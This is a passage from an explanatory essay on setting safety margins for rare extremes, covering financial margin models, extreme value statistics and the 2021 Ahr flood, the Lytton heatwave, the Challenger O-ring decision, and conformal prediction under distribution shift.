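The sales lower prices and raise volatility, which raises the next day's margin for everybody else. In calm markets the reverse happens, and low margins encourage larger positions. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy also point out that competition can put the designers of margin models under commercial pressure to keep estimates low.

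A market buffer differs from the operator's limit because the size of a fall in gilts depends partly on how thin their holders' buffers are, whereas the equipment she buys doesn't affect how hot an evening gets. Past yields reflect how much funds were borrowing at the time. If funds have borrowed more since then, the same bad news can cause a larger move, and even a complete record of past shocks would understate it.

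### What the repairs buy and cost

Filtered historical simulation deals with the slowness of a long window. The bank divides each past price change by an estimate of volatility on that day, then multiplies by its estimate of volatility now:

$$x_i^{*}=x_i\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{now}}}{\sigma_i}.$$

Filtered historical simulation rescales past returns to current volatility, so a 2% fall on a day when the standard deviation was 1% becomes a 6% fall if the standard deviation is now 3%. The estimated loss can therefore exceed the worst loss in the window, which is impossible in plain historical simulation. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy report that filtered models often give better estimates than plain ones.

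Filtering would probably have helped UBS catch up with rising volatility, but not measure the risk in its hedged bonds. If the model shows no loss on a hedged bond on any past day, tripling the past price changes still gives no loss.

Filtering could have made matters worse for the franc. Suppose it moved 3% on a day in 2011 when the standard deviation was 1.5%. With the standard deviation down to 0.05% under the floor, the filter would scale that move down to 0.1%, so the few useful moves in a 1,000-day window would shrink to almost nothing. Filtering also makes margins more procyclical because it is designed to react quickly to volatility.

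Some banks tried calculating value at risk from both a 100-day and a 2,500-day window and using the higher figure. This method responds to recent turmoil while still taking older turmoil into account, but Gurrola-Perez and Murphy did not find it entirely satisfactory. Neither figure can exceed the worst day's loss in its window, and many prices lack a ten-year history, so the bank has to fill the gaps with guesses. *VAR lookbacks should shift dynamically, research suggests* describes a proposal to detect regime changes statistically and adjust the window's length to match. That might have helped in 2007 and 2008, when the turmoil lasted for months. But for holders of euros on 15 January 2015, the first price move that showed the new regime also caused the loss.

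Expected shortfall has a different aim. It is the average loss on the days beyond a quantile, so it takes account of how bad the bad days are. The Basel Committee's later proposals replaced 99% value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall, which for a 500-day window means averaging the worst twelve or thirteen losses. Danielsson and Zhou compared the two measures. If the probability of a loss above $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, then far out in the tail their ratio is approximately

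$$\frac{\text{expected shortfall (97.5\%)}}{\text{value at risk (99\%)}}\approx\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,2.5^{-1/\alpha}.$$

This is about 1.10 for $\alpha=3$ and 1.04 for $\alpha=5$, and under a normal distribution the two measures are almost identical. So the change adds at most about 10% for typical tails, and the bank could get the same result by multiplying its old figure by a constant.

Expected shortfall is also noisier than value at risk when tails are heavy. For the same amount of data, its relative variance is $4(\alpha-1)/(5(\alpha-2))$ times that of value at risk, which is 60% more when $\alpha=3$. It is more precise only when tails are lighter than $\alpha=6$. An average of losses from the window can't exceed the worst of them, so expected shortfall calculated by historical simulation would not have helped against a move like the franc's.

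A mandatory stress period works better against procyclicality. In 2009 the Basel Committee introduced stressed value at risk, which a bank calculates for today's portfolio using prices from a past year of severe stress. Because the bad year never drops out of the data, a few calm years can't reduce this part of the requirement. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy say that stressed value at risk significantly reduced the procyclicality of banks' capital for market risk. The drawback is that banks have to hold more capital in calm times.

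A margin based on a past crisis protects only against similar crises. An LDI fund that had prepared for March 2020, which included the worst four days in over twenty years of data, would still have covered less than half of the rise in gilt yields in September 2022. Before January 2015, a bank that used 2008 as its stress year would have had no example of the Swiss franc's floor ending, because the floor did not exist in 2008.

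A margin floor is a minimum margin that applies however calm the market is. Suppose the clearing house in the earlier example never asks for less than 4%. The fund can then hold only £250 million in the calm year, and when the requirement reaches 6% it has to sell £83 million instead of £333 million. The drawback is that its position can be only half as large in every calm year. If the fund uses the position as a hedge, it has to tie up more cash or leave part of its risk uncovered.

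In March 2023 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that liability-driven investment (LDI) funds should be able to absorb a yield rise of at least 250 basis points. The Bank's staff included about 170 basis points to cover a one-in-100-year five-day shock, which is about the size of the September 2022 move. The other 80 or so are the 99.8% quantile of five-day moves over the previous ten years. In April 2023 The Pensions Regulator's *Using leveraged liability-driven investment* (2023) gave pension trustees guidance on managing the risk.

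That second part shows that a long lookback may contribute little, even when it includes the disaster. Ten years contain about 2,500 overlapping five-day periods, and only five of them lie above the 99.8% quantile. A single terrible day falls within five overlapping periods, so it can account for all five and leave the quantile almost unchanged. The ten years to March 2023 included the September crisis, and the quantile was still less than half of the move that had just occurred. Overlapping periods also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Danielsson and Zhou show that, with heavy tails, using overlapping five-day periods makes the variance of the estimate about five times as large.

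Together, the two parts exceed the worst move on record by nearly half, so the Bank has in effect used the operator's rule with a bigger percentage. The extra is meant to leave a fund with something after a severe shock while it waits for new money. The Bank also allows funds to draw the buffer down in a crisis. Otherwise, a fund would have to sell gilts as soon as yields rose to keep its 250 basis points intact, and the buffer is meant to prevent such sales.

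The fund with £300 million of gilts would now need £150 million of its own money instead of £100 million. Breeden argues in *The building blocks of resilience* that pension schemes benefit from a usable buffer, because without one they lose their hedges when they most need them and sell at temporarily depressed prices. The extra £50 million also makes forced selling less likely across the market. If enough funds hold it, a shock like the one in September 2022 should move yields by less than 170 basis points. Nobody can check this against the old data, because they come from a market with smaller buffers.

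## What does extreme value theory add, and how did it fare on the river Ahr?

The operator can't bound her 99.9% quantile from 250 readings without assuming something about the tail. Extreme value theory gives her grounds for choosing that assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the far tails of very different distributions have similar shapes that a few numbers can describe. Hydrologists use this to estimate floods larger than any they have measured.

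### Two limit theorems

One theorem concerns block maxima. The analyst splits a long record into blocks of equal length, usually years, and keeps only the highest value in each. As the blocks get longer, the distribution of the maximum may settle down, after suitable rescaling, to a fixed shape. If it does, that shape must be a generalised extreme value distribution, or GEV:

$$\Pr(M\le x)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

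Here $\mu$ is the location, roughly where a typical maximum lies, and $\sigma$ is the scale, which measures how widely the maxima scatter but is not their standard deviation. The tail index $\xi$ measures how heavy the tail is. At $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma})$.

An exponential tail shows where this odd double exponential comes from. If one reading exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, then the maximum of $n$ independent readings stays below $\ln n + x$ with probability

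$$\left(1-\frac{e^{-x}}{n}\right)^n \to \exp(-e^{-x}).$$

A larger sample moves the maximum up by $\ln n$ but leaves the scatter around it unchanged. Under a Pareto tail with exponent $\alpha$, the maximum grows in proportion to $n^{1/\alpha}$, and the tail index $\xi$ is $1/\alpha$. The Pareto tail in the operator's earlier example, with exponent 2, has $\xi=0.5$. The normal distribution has $\xi=0$. A negative $\xi$ means the variable has an upper limit, at $\mu+\sigma/|\xi|$.

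Annual maxima waste data, because a year's second-largest flood may be bigger than the largest of the year before. The other theorem lets the analyst keep every value above a high threshold $u$. For a high enough threshold, the excess $Y$ above it approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

or $e^{-y/\sigma}$ when $\xi=0$. The tail index is the same as in the GEV, although the scale generally isn't.

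Both theorems assume that the readings are independent draws from one distribution. Mild dependence does little harm. For example, if a flood lasts three days and gives three high readings, the analyst can keep just the peak. A trend is more serious, because the readings then come from different distributions.

The theorems also describe a limit, without showing how close a particular record is to it. For normally distributed readings, convergence is notoriously slow. A one-year block contains 365 daily flows but perhaps only a handful of separate floods, so its effective sample size may be much smaller than 365.

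### From a threshold to a thousand years

Suppose a river exceeds the threshold $u$ once a year on average. The level it exceeds once in $m$ years is then the one that an excess passes with probability $1/m$. Solving the generalised Pareto formula for that level gives

$$x(m)=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\,(m^{\xi}-1),$$

or $u+\sigma\ln m$ when $\xi=0$. Hydrologists call $x(m)$ a return level and $m$ its return period, which is the average time between events of at least that size if the model is right and conditions stay the same. The name misleads people into expecting a century of peace after a 100-year flood. In fact a 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening every year, a 26% chance over 30 years and a 63% chance over a century.

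With $u=100$ and $\sigma=20$, four values of $\xi$ give these return levels:

| Tail index ξ | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 137 | 160 | 175 |
| 0 | 146 | 192 | 238 |
| 0.2 | 158 | 251 | 398 |
| 0.4 | 176 | 365 | 842 |

An analyst with a few decades of data would struggle to tell these rivers apart, because their 10-year levels differ by less than a third and one wet decade could explain that difference. Yet the 1,000-year level in the last row is almost five times the level in the first. A wall built to 250 would have a comfortable margin on two of these rivers and an inadequate one on the others.

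Return periods are even more sensitive to $\xi$ than return levels are. The river reaches 300 about once in 56 years if $\xi=0.4$, about once in 243 years if $\xi=0.2$, and once in 22,000 years if $\xi=0$. If $\xi=-0.2$, it can't reach 300, because the upper limit is 200.

### How well can anyone know ξ?

When the analyst estimates $\xi$ by maximum likelihood from $k$ exceedances, its standard error is about

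$$\frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Take 74 exceedances, one a year for 74 years, and an estimate of 0.1. The standard error is 0.13, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.35. The data are compatible with a hard upper limit and also with a tail about as heavy as that of stock market losses. If $\sigma$ stays at 20, the 1,000-year level is 186 at one end of the interval and 684 at the other. (In a real fit, a higher $\xi$ tends to come with a lower $\sigma$, which narrows the range somewhat.)

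To reduce the standard error to 0.05 at this $\xi$, the analyst would need 484 exceedances, which would take almost five centuries to collect at one a year. She can get more exceedances immediately by lowering the threshold, but then she is fitting the tail to fairly ordinary floods, and the theorem applies only to high thresholds. Choosing the length of a trailing window involves the same kind of compromise, because a longer window adds data that are less relevant.

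The electricity operator is worse off. If she treats the top 25 of her 250 readings as the tail, the standard error of her estimate of $\xi$ is at least 0.2 when $\xi$ is zero or positive. Her 95% interval would cover most or all of the range in the table.

### A river with a 74-year record

The Ahr is a small river that runs 86 kilometres from the Eifel hills in western Germany to the Rhine. Its average flow at the Altenahr gauge is about 7 cubic metres a second. Roggenkamp (2022), in *Das Ahr-Hochwasser im Juli 2021*, gives the highest flow the gauge had measured as 236 cubic metres a second, on 2 June 2016. Local people and the state's environment agency both regarded that as the flood of the century, as the agency's calculated 100-year flow was 241 cubic metres a second.

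German states also publish maps of the area an extreme flood would cover, and towns use them to plan buildings and evacuations. Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) report in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser* that the agency obtained the extreme flow for the Ahr by multiplying the 100-year flow by 1.26. That comes to about 304 cubic metres a second. The operator's rule, a quarter above the worst reading, would have given 295.

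On 14 July 2021, an average of 103 millimetres of rain fell on the Ahr basin within 24 hours, one and a half times the normal total for all of July. The ground was already wet. Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues (2022) report in *Hochwasser im Juli 2021*, the environment agency's report on the disaster, that the water at Altenahr rose by about seven metres in six hours. The gauge there last recorded 5.75 metres, at a quarter to nine in the evening, before the flood destroyed it. Watermarks put the peak at about ten metres, around two in the morning. The highest level the gauge had recorded before this flood was 3.7 metres.

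In the Ahr valley, 134 people died. Just over half of them lived in the town of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where the official map of an extreme flood had shown relatively little danger to built-up areas.

Nobody measured the peak flow. A first reconstruction from flood marks gave 1,000 to 1,200 cubic metres a second at Altenahr, while Berkler and colleagues estimate 750 to 1,000. These estimates are two and a half to four times the flow on the map.

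Another state's rule would not have made the flood map adequate. Lower Saxony multiplies the 100-year flow by 1.6, which gives 386 m³/s on the Ahr. Brandenburg and Saxony-Anhalt use the 200-year flow, which is even lower. Baden-Württemberg's method gives roughly a 1,000-year flow, but that also has to be estimated from the gauge data.

### Once in 100 million years

Vorogushyn and colleagues made that estimate after the flood by fitting a GEV to the highest flow in each of the 74 years from 1946 to 2019. The curve matched the measured peaks very well. Its tail index was 0.06, and its 1,000-year flow was only 322.

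For the 2021 flood they assumed a peak flow of 1,090, in the middle of the first reconstruction's range. The fitted curve gives such a flow a return period of more than 100 million years. Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021*, call this "very unrealistic" and take it as a sign of the limits of extreme value statistics for rare events.

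It is possible to see how the number arises. The published return levels imply a location of about 73 and a scale of about 29. The return period of 1,090 is then approximately

$$\left[1+0.06\times\frac{1090-73}{29}\right]^{1/0.06}\approx 150\text{ million years}.$$

The exponent $1/0.06$ is nearly 17, so a slight error in $\xi$ changes the return period greatly. With 74 values and an estimate of 0.06, the standard error is about 0.12, though the formula for it applies to excesses over a threshold and gives only the rough size of the error for annual maxima. The upper end of the 95% interval is then about 0.30. Raising $\xi$ to 0.30, with the location and scale unchanged, reduces the return period from 150 million years to about 3,400.

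The gauge data never really supported the claim that such a flood was practically impossible, because they contained too few large floods to show how heavy the tail was. An analyst who reported the interval for $\xi$ along with the estimate would have given people in the valley accurate information, but it would not have helped them much in deciding how high to build.

Raising the return period doesn't solve the problem either, because the error is in the shape of the curve's tail. Even the 10,000-year flow, which sounds like an extremely cautious level to plan for, is only about 430 on the same curve, less than half of 1,090.

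### Marks on the walls

Marks on several houses and a road tunnel along the Ahr provided other evidence, showing how high the water came in earlier floods. Seven years before the disaster, Roggenkamp and Herget (2014), in *Reconstructing Peak Discharges of Historic Floods of the River Ahr, Germany*, estimated the peak flows of five of these floods.

A water level can't be compared across centuries, because people straighten rivers and build on their banks. Roggenkamp and Herget therefore reconstructed the shape of the valley floor from old maps, photographs and drawings of bridges, and used Manning's equation, a standard formula of hydraulics:

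$$Q=\frac{A\,R^{2/3}\,S^{1/2}}{n}.$$

The flow $Q$ depends on the cross-section $A$ that the water filled, the slope $S$ and the roughness $n$ of the ground. $R$ is the cross-section divided by the length of its wetted edge. In the 1910 flood at Neuenahr, the river channel had a cross-section of 99 square metres and the water moved at about 4 metres a second, so the channel carried around 405 cubic metres a second. Water flowing over the banks and the flooded land beside them brought the total to about 590.

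Roughness is the hardest part to judge, so they gave a range for each flow. They also used photographs of water in a tunnel to calculate the flows of two floods that the gauge had measured, in 1984 and 1988. The results were 5–7% too low, which is good agreement for this kind of calculation.

The reconstructed flows at Altenahr look quite different from the gauge's record:

| Flood | Peak flow at Altenahr (m³/s) |
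|---|---|
| July 1804 | 1,090 (850–1,440) |
| June 1888 | 280 (230–360) |
| June 1910 | 500 (410–630) |
| January 1918 | 240 (190–300) |
| January 1920 | 170 (140–220) |
| June 2016 | 236, measured |
| July 2021 | 750–1,200, reconstructed |

The 1804 flood killed 63 people and the 1910 flood killed 52. Roggenkamp and Herget warned in 2014 that anyone who ignored these floods would underestimate the current danger.

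The agency nevertheless left the older floods out of its 100-year flow. Continuous measurements begin only in 1946, and German guidance on flood maps doesn't explicitly require including earlier floods. Hesitating to use them is reasonable, because the marks are scattered, converting them into flows is laborious, and engineers have changed many rivers so much that an old flow may no longer be a guide. The 1804 value for Altenahr is also indirect. Vorogushyn and colleagues took the flow at a mark in Dernau, about ten kilometres downstream, and reduced it by 10%.

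But even the lowest estimate for 1804 is 850, which is 2.8 times the flow on the official map. Leaving the flood out because nobody knows its size to within 30% treats it as if it had never happened, which is a much larger error.

To add the five floods to the gauge data, Vorogushyn and colleagues filled the unrecorded years before 1946 with values drawn at random from the measured peaks, using only peaks too small for people to have marked. They drew each historical flood's flow from its range, fitted a GEV to the whole series, and repeated this 10,000 times. They also began the series some years before 1804, because a record that starts with a great flood makes great floods look too common. The extended series were 228 to 260 years long.

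The median tail index rose from 0.06 to 0.26 (range about 0.1 to 0.4). The median 1,000-year flow nearly doubled, from 322 to 609. The median return period of the 2021 flood fell to 8,663 years (90% interval 2,645 to 58,731).

The new curve barely differs from the old one for ordinary floods. Its published return levels imply a location of about 65 and a scale of about 28, compared with 73 and 29 before. The 10-year flow is about 151 on the new curve and 143 on the old one, a 6% difference, but the 1,000-year flows differ by almost 90%. An engineer comparing both curves with the last few decades of data at Altenahr would have had no strong reason to prefer either.

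### Twice in 218 years

A median of about 8,600 years is far more sensible than 100 million, but it still looks wrong. The river's flow peaked at about 1,090 cubic metres a second in 1804 and at roughly the same level in 2021. If such floods come once in 8,663 years, the chance of two or more within 218 years is about one in 3,000. At the lower end of the interval, 2,645 years, it is about one in 300. These odds make the model look somewhat worse than it is, because the 218 years begin and end with a great flood, but they are still poor.

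Part of the problem may be the estimate of the 2021 peak. If the true flow was 750, the bottom of the range that Berkler and colleagues give, the same curve implies a return period of about 2,100 years. That reduces the problem for 2021 but does not change the result for 1804.

Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect a deeper problem with their curve, which misses the largest historical floods even though those floods are in the series, because the many small floods dominate the fit. The flows of 1804 and 1910 both lie outside its 90% interval. Those floods may have been rarer than they appear in the record. Or the river may have a mixed population of floods, in which the very large ones arise from different weather or a different way of collecting water than the small ones. In that case no single curve is appropriate, and great floods could be much more likely than the GEV implies.

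The dates of the floods support this. Most annual peaks at Altenahr come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910, 2016 and 2021 all came in June or July. The floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 followed persistent heavy rain, whereas Roggenkamp and Herget attribute the smaller floods of 1918 and 1920 to melting snow.

An invented river shows how misleading a mixture of flood types can be. Its winter floods exceed 100 once a year on average, by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 20. Once in 50 years on average, a violent summer storm causes a flood that exceeds 100 by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 200. With winter floods alone, the river would exceed 150 about once in 12 years. The summer storms make that once in 10 years, a difference nobody would notice. But they raise the frequency of floods above 300 from once in 22,000 years to once in 135 years.

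In 74 years, this river has one or two summer storms on average, and there is a 58% chance that none of them reaches 300. Almost all the annual maxima therefore come from winter floods, which determine the shape of the fitted curve. The limit theorem is still true, but blocks of one year are too short for it to help. Over blocks of a thousand years, nearly every maximum would be a summer flood, and the maxima would follow a GEV with quite different parameters.

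This is close to the case described earlier, where a kind of event is missing from the data, although on the Ahr it wasn't entirely missing. The gauge recorded the June 2016 flood at 236 cubic metres per second, just below the calculated 100-year flow. It looked like a slightly larger version of the usual flood.

Hydrologists can fit separate distributions to the winter and summer halves of the year. If the two are independent, the chance that a whole year stays below $x$ is the product

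$$F(x)=F_{\text{winter}}(x)\,F_{\text{summer}}(x).$$

Berkler and colleagues tried this for Altenahr and got a provisional return period of 450 to 550 years for the 2021 flood. A single GEV fitted to data that included the historical floods and the 2021 flood gave about 850 years, assuming a peak of 1,000. Without the historical floods, they could not fit any distribution to the gauge series once they added 2021, because that year's flood lay far outside the confidence range of every function.

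Competent analysts have given return periods of 100 million, 8,600, 850 and about 500 years for the same flood. The shorter estimates have an unfair advantage because the analysts who made them knew about the flood and included it in the fit. They also agree better with the history of the Ahr, which has had two such floods since 1804. However, fitting a mixture splits the record, which leaves fewer large summer floods for estimating the summer tail, and that tail now determines the answer.

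### Was it the climate?

A distribution shift could also explain a flood that doesn't fit the old record. Ludwig and colleagues cite World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists who study how warming changes the odds of particular disasters. The group estimated that rain like that of July 2021 had become between 1.2 and 9 times as likely as in a climate 1.2 °C cooler.

A factor of nine matters a great deal to people in the valley, but it is too small to make the gauge-based curve plausible, because 100 million years divided by nine is still 11 million. Ludwig and colleagues also simulated the same weather in a climate 2 °C warmer, and found 18% more rain and a flood peak 39% higher at Altenahr. Even if warming had already raised the extreme flow by 39%, the figure on the map would have risen only from 304 to about 423.

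The old estimate was wrong mainly because of the years it was based on. Climate change probably made the 2021 disaster more likely and somewhat worse, and it is a reason to expect more such floods, but the flood of 1804 happened before most of the warming.

The valley had also changed in a way that the flow statistics leave out. In 1804 the water could spread across a thinly settled valley floor. By 2021 people had built over much of it, so a similar flow rose higher, as Roggenkamp points out from the marks on a house in Dernau. This narrowed the safety margin, because a smaller flow could now do harm.

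Trees and wreckage made the flood worse by blocking the bridges. Water backed up behind them, and some bridges then gave way and released a surge. Berkler and colleagues estimate that without this the peak at Altenahr would have been two to three metres lower. Vorogushyn and colleagues calculated a level of 7.29 metres for a flow of 1,090 cubic metres per second, without allowing for blocked bridges, but the flood marks show about ten metres. Even with a perfect estimate of the flow, the predicted water level would therefore have been almost three metres too low.

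### What lies in the mud

The written record goes back only to a few vague medieval descriptions, so geographers have looked for evidence of older floods in the ground. After the 2021 disaster, a team led by Christoph Zielhofer drilled cores from the floodplain near the village of Mayschoß. Leipzig University's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (January 2026) reports that the sediments contain deposits from the floods of 2021, 1910 and 1804, and from a previously unknown flood around the end of the fifth century. The abstract of a talk on the same work, *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr River reveal recurring high magnitude flood events*, dates this earliest flood to roughly the sixth century.

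Four great floods in some 1,500 years would average one every 375 years or so. The researchers conclude that such floods are normal in the Ahr valley over centuries to millennia. They found no clear connection between the severe floods and Central Europe's climate history, though the documented ones came mostly in summer.

The floodplain doesn't preserve evidence of small and medium floods, so nobody can fit a complete distribution to the sediment record. Three of the four floods occurred in the last 220 years, which suggests either that the cores are missing some older floods or that the rate has changed. The 1910 flood also appears about as large as the 2021 flood in the sediments, although its flow was probably about half as large.

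The sediments agree quite well with the curve that includes the historical floods, at least for floods the size of the one in 1910. That curve gives a flow of 500 a return period of about 500 years, which implies about three such floods in 1,500 years, and the cores contain evidence of four. The cores don't show whether a flow of 1,090 comes once in 850 years or once in 8,600, but they make it hard to regard the 1804 flood as a freak event that planners could reasonably ignore.

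Vorogushyn and colleagues propose that all German states base their extreme-flood maps on roughly a 1,000-year flow. On the Ahr that would be 609 cubic metres a second if the estimate includes the historical floods, twice the old figure but still far below the 2021 flow. They therefore want the maps to also show either the largest reliably documented flood or a simulated worst case. When they ran the 1804 flow through a model of the present valley, the flooded area was close to that of July 2021.

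A planner who ignored the fitted curves and simply mapped the flood of 1804 would have warned most of the people who needed it. Vorogushyn and colleagues call it speculation whether those people would have left in time.

### Heat above the upper limit

Two weeks before the Ahr flood, an extreme heatwave hit the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada. On 29 June 2021 the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C. Canada's previous record, from 1937, was 45.0 °C.

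For hot days, the fitted tail index is usually negative, so the fitted curve has an upper limit. This seems physically sensible, since air temperature can't rise forever. World Weather Attribution fitted a GEV to the region's hottest day of each year and let the location parameter rise with global temperature to allow for warming. When they used only the years before 2021, the upper limit for the present climate was below the temperature reached in the heatwave, so the model gave the heatwave a probability of zero.

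Sampling error in the shape parameter $\xi$ can make a possible event look impossible, as an invented example shows. Suppose the temperature of the hottest day of the year has a location of 32 °C and a scale of 1.5 °C, and one day reaches 39.5 °C. With $\xi=-0.25$, the upper limit of the distribution is 38 °C, so such a day is impossible. With $\xi=-0.15$, it occurs about once in 10,000 years, and with $\xi=-0.10$, about once in 1,000. After 70 years of data, the standard error of $\xi$ is around 0.09, so the highest and lowest of these three values are less than two standard errors apart.

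The group responded by including the heatwave itself in the fit, which raised the upper limit. They then estimated a return period of about 1,000 years in the climate of 2021, with a wide margin of error. They also concluded that the heat would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming.

Including the event is hard to avoid, because a model that rules out something that has just happened is wrong. But including it introduces a bias. Scientists chose this region and this year because of the heat, much as the researcher in Thomas's example chose his centenarians because they had survived. A record chosen for its last value makes that value look too common, so the true return period may well be longer than 1,000 years. Leaving the event out errs in the opposite direction, because it discards the most informative observation about the tail.

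The group also left open whether the heatwave was very bad luck or whether something had changed that their model didn't include, such as dry soils adding more to the heat than they used to. One more temperature reading isn't enough to tell which. Other researchers have used physics to look for the upper limit, by working out how hot the air near the ground can become before it rises and forms a storm that breaks up the heat, or by using climate models to simulate many more years than anyone has measured. These limits depend on the physics being right, but they don't change with each new summer of data.

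## Can a margin keep up when the distribution changes?

A planner who fits a curve to old floods or temperatures must assume that the next event comes from the same distribution, or from one that has changed in a known way. Some newer methods correct the margin as conditions change, and their guarantees need no assumption about the shape of the tail. How much they help depends on how far the new conditions are from the old ones. The space shuttle Challenger is a hard case because the temperature forecast for its launch was far outside the range of earlier launches.

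### Twenty-two degrees colder

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on some flights hot gas had eroded them or blown past them. On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 31 °F (−1 °C). The coldest earlier launch had been at 53 °F (12 °C). In a three-hour teleconference that night, described in a University of Waterloo handout, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 °F, but their managers reversed the advice. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the people who made the final decision never learned of the engineers' recommendation. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the air had warmed to 36 °F by launch, still 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. A joint leaked, and all seven astronauts died.

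The managers had looked at temperature, but only for the flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights ranged from 53 to 75 °F and showed no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63 °F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

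Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later fitted a logistic regression, a curve that gives the probability of damage at each temperature, to data from 23 of the earlier launches. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31 °F and about 2% at 60 °F.

The figure for 31 °F is very uncertain because it is extrapolated 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. A simple version of the regression, which uses only whether each flight had any damage, puts the probability of damage at 31 °F above 99.9%, but the 95% interval runs from 48% to nearly 100%. Even that interval depends on the curve keeping its shape down to 31 °F, and estimating the probability of disaster from the probability of damage takes further assumptions. Still, NASA didn't need a precise figure to see that waiting for a warmer day would be much safer.

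### A safety factor of three

Before the launch, officials noted that erosion on an earlier cold flight had reached only a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that this misused the term. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers didn't understand the joint.

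NASA also had a model of the maximum possible erosion, but Feynman pointed out that part of it was a curve fitted to scattered data. Some points lay at twice the fitted curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. In 1984 the predicted maximum was 0.090 inches, and a test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches, when the latest predicted maximum was 0.070. The prediction applied to rings that sealed, and this one never had, so it was a missing kind in the sense used earlier. NASA blamed the leak test, changed it, and continued flying.

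No shuttle had been lost in 24 flights, but by the rule of three, that was only enough to put the chance of a loss per flight below about 12% with 95% confidence. Feynman reports that NASA's managers estimated the chance at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

### A margin from ranked errors

Suppose the electricity operator now forecasts each day's peak load from the weather and wants a margin above the forecast. Split conformal prediction gives her one that works with any forecasting model. She sets aside $n$ days that she didn't use to build the model, called calibration days, and records how far each day's load exceeded its forecast. (The error is negative if the load was lower.) She ranks these errors from smallest to largest and takes as her margin the one in position

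$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the miss rate she will accept and the brackets mean rounding up.

If the days are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions, as with the operator's old maximum. The coverage, which is the probability that the load stays within the margin, is therefore $k/(n+1)$, and this is at least $1-\alpha$. With 250 errors and $\alpha=5\%$, she uses the 239th smallest, and her coverage is 239/251, or 95.2%.

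With $\alpha=0.1\%$, the formula sets the margin to the 251st smallest of 250 errors. No such error exists, so the margin is infinite, as it is whenever $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$. An infinite margin is useless for buying equipment, but it is consistent with the earlier result that 250 readings alone can't bound the 99.9% quantile.

### What a shift costs

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage the operator can lose when the days are not exchangeable. Their result uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let $d_i$ be this distance between the sequence of days as it is and the same sequence with day $i$ and the new day swapped. If she gives day $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, her coverage falls short of $1-\alpha$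 by at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary method, whose miss rate exceeds the target by at most about the average of the $d_i$. Suppose every $d_i$ is 1%. An operator who accepts misses on 10% of days may get up to 11%, which hardly matters. If she accepts only 0.1%, she may get up to 1.1%, eleven times what she planned for. Barber and colleagues give the same warning about very small values of $\alpha$, and the dangerous events here nearly always have small probabilities.

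The formula implies that days that probably differ from today should get less weight. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends weighting recent data more heavily for this reason. Barber and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on 3,444 readings from the Australian electricity market of the late 1990s, predicting how much power flowed between two states. They aimed for 90% coverage. The ordinary method covered 85.2% of readings, while a version that reduced the weight by 1% for each step into the past covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the readings, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so its shortfall on the original data came from changes over time.

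However, discounting old data makes small miss rates harder to guarantee. Suppose past days have weights $\rho$, $\rho^2$, $\rho^3$ and so on, starting with the most recent. These add up to at most $\rho/(1-\rho)$, so the new day, which has weight 1, makes up at least $1-\rho$ of the total. The method treats the new day's unknown error as infinite, so the margin is finite only if the miss rate $\alpha$ is at least $1-\rho$. The Australian forecasts used $\rho=0.99$, so they could not have given a finite margin for any miss rate below 1%.

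Now suppose the days are independent and their distribution drifts by at most $\varepsilon$ a day in total variation. Barber and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is then at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. With a finite margin, the lowest miss rate this result can guarantee is therefore

$$(1-\rho)+\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\rho}\;\ge\;2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

If the daily drift $\varepsilon$ is 0.01%, the lowest miss rate the operator can guarantee is 2.8%, even with unlimited old data and the best choice of $\rho$. To guarantee 0.1% this way, she would need a drift below about one part in eight million a day. These are worst cases, and her actual miss rate could be much lower, but she could not guarantee it.

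### Reweighting for known changes

If the person setting the margin knows how conditions will change, she can weight past days by their conditions instead of their age. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. It weights each past error by how common its conditions will be, divided by how common they were in the past data.

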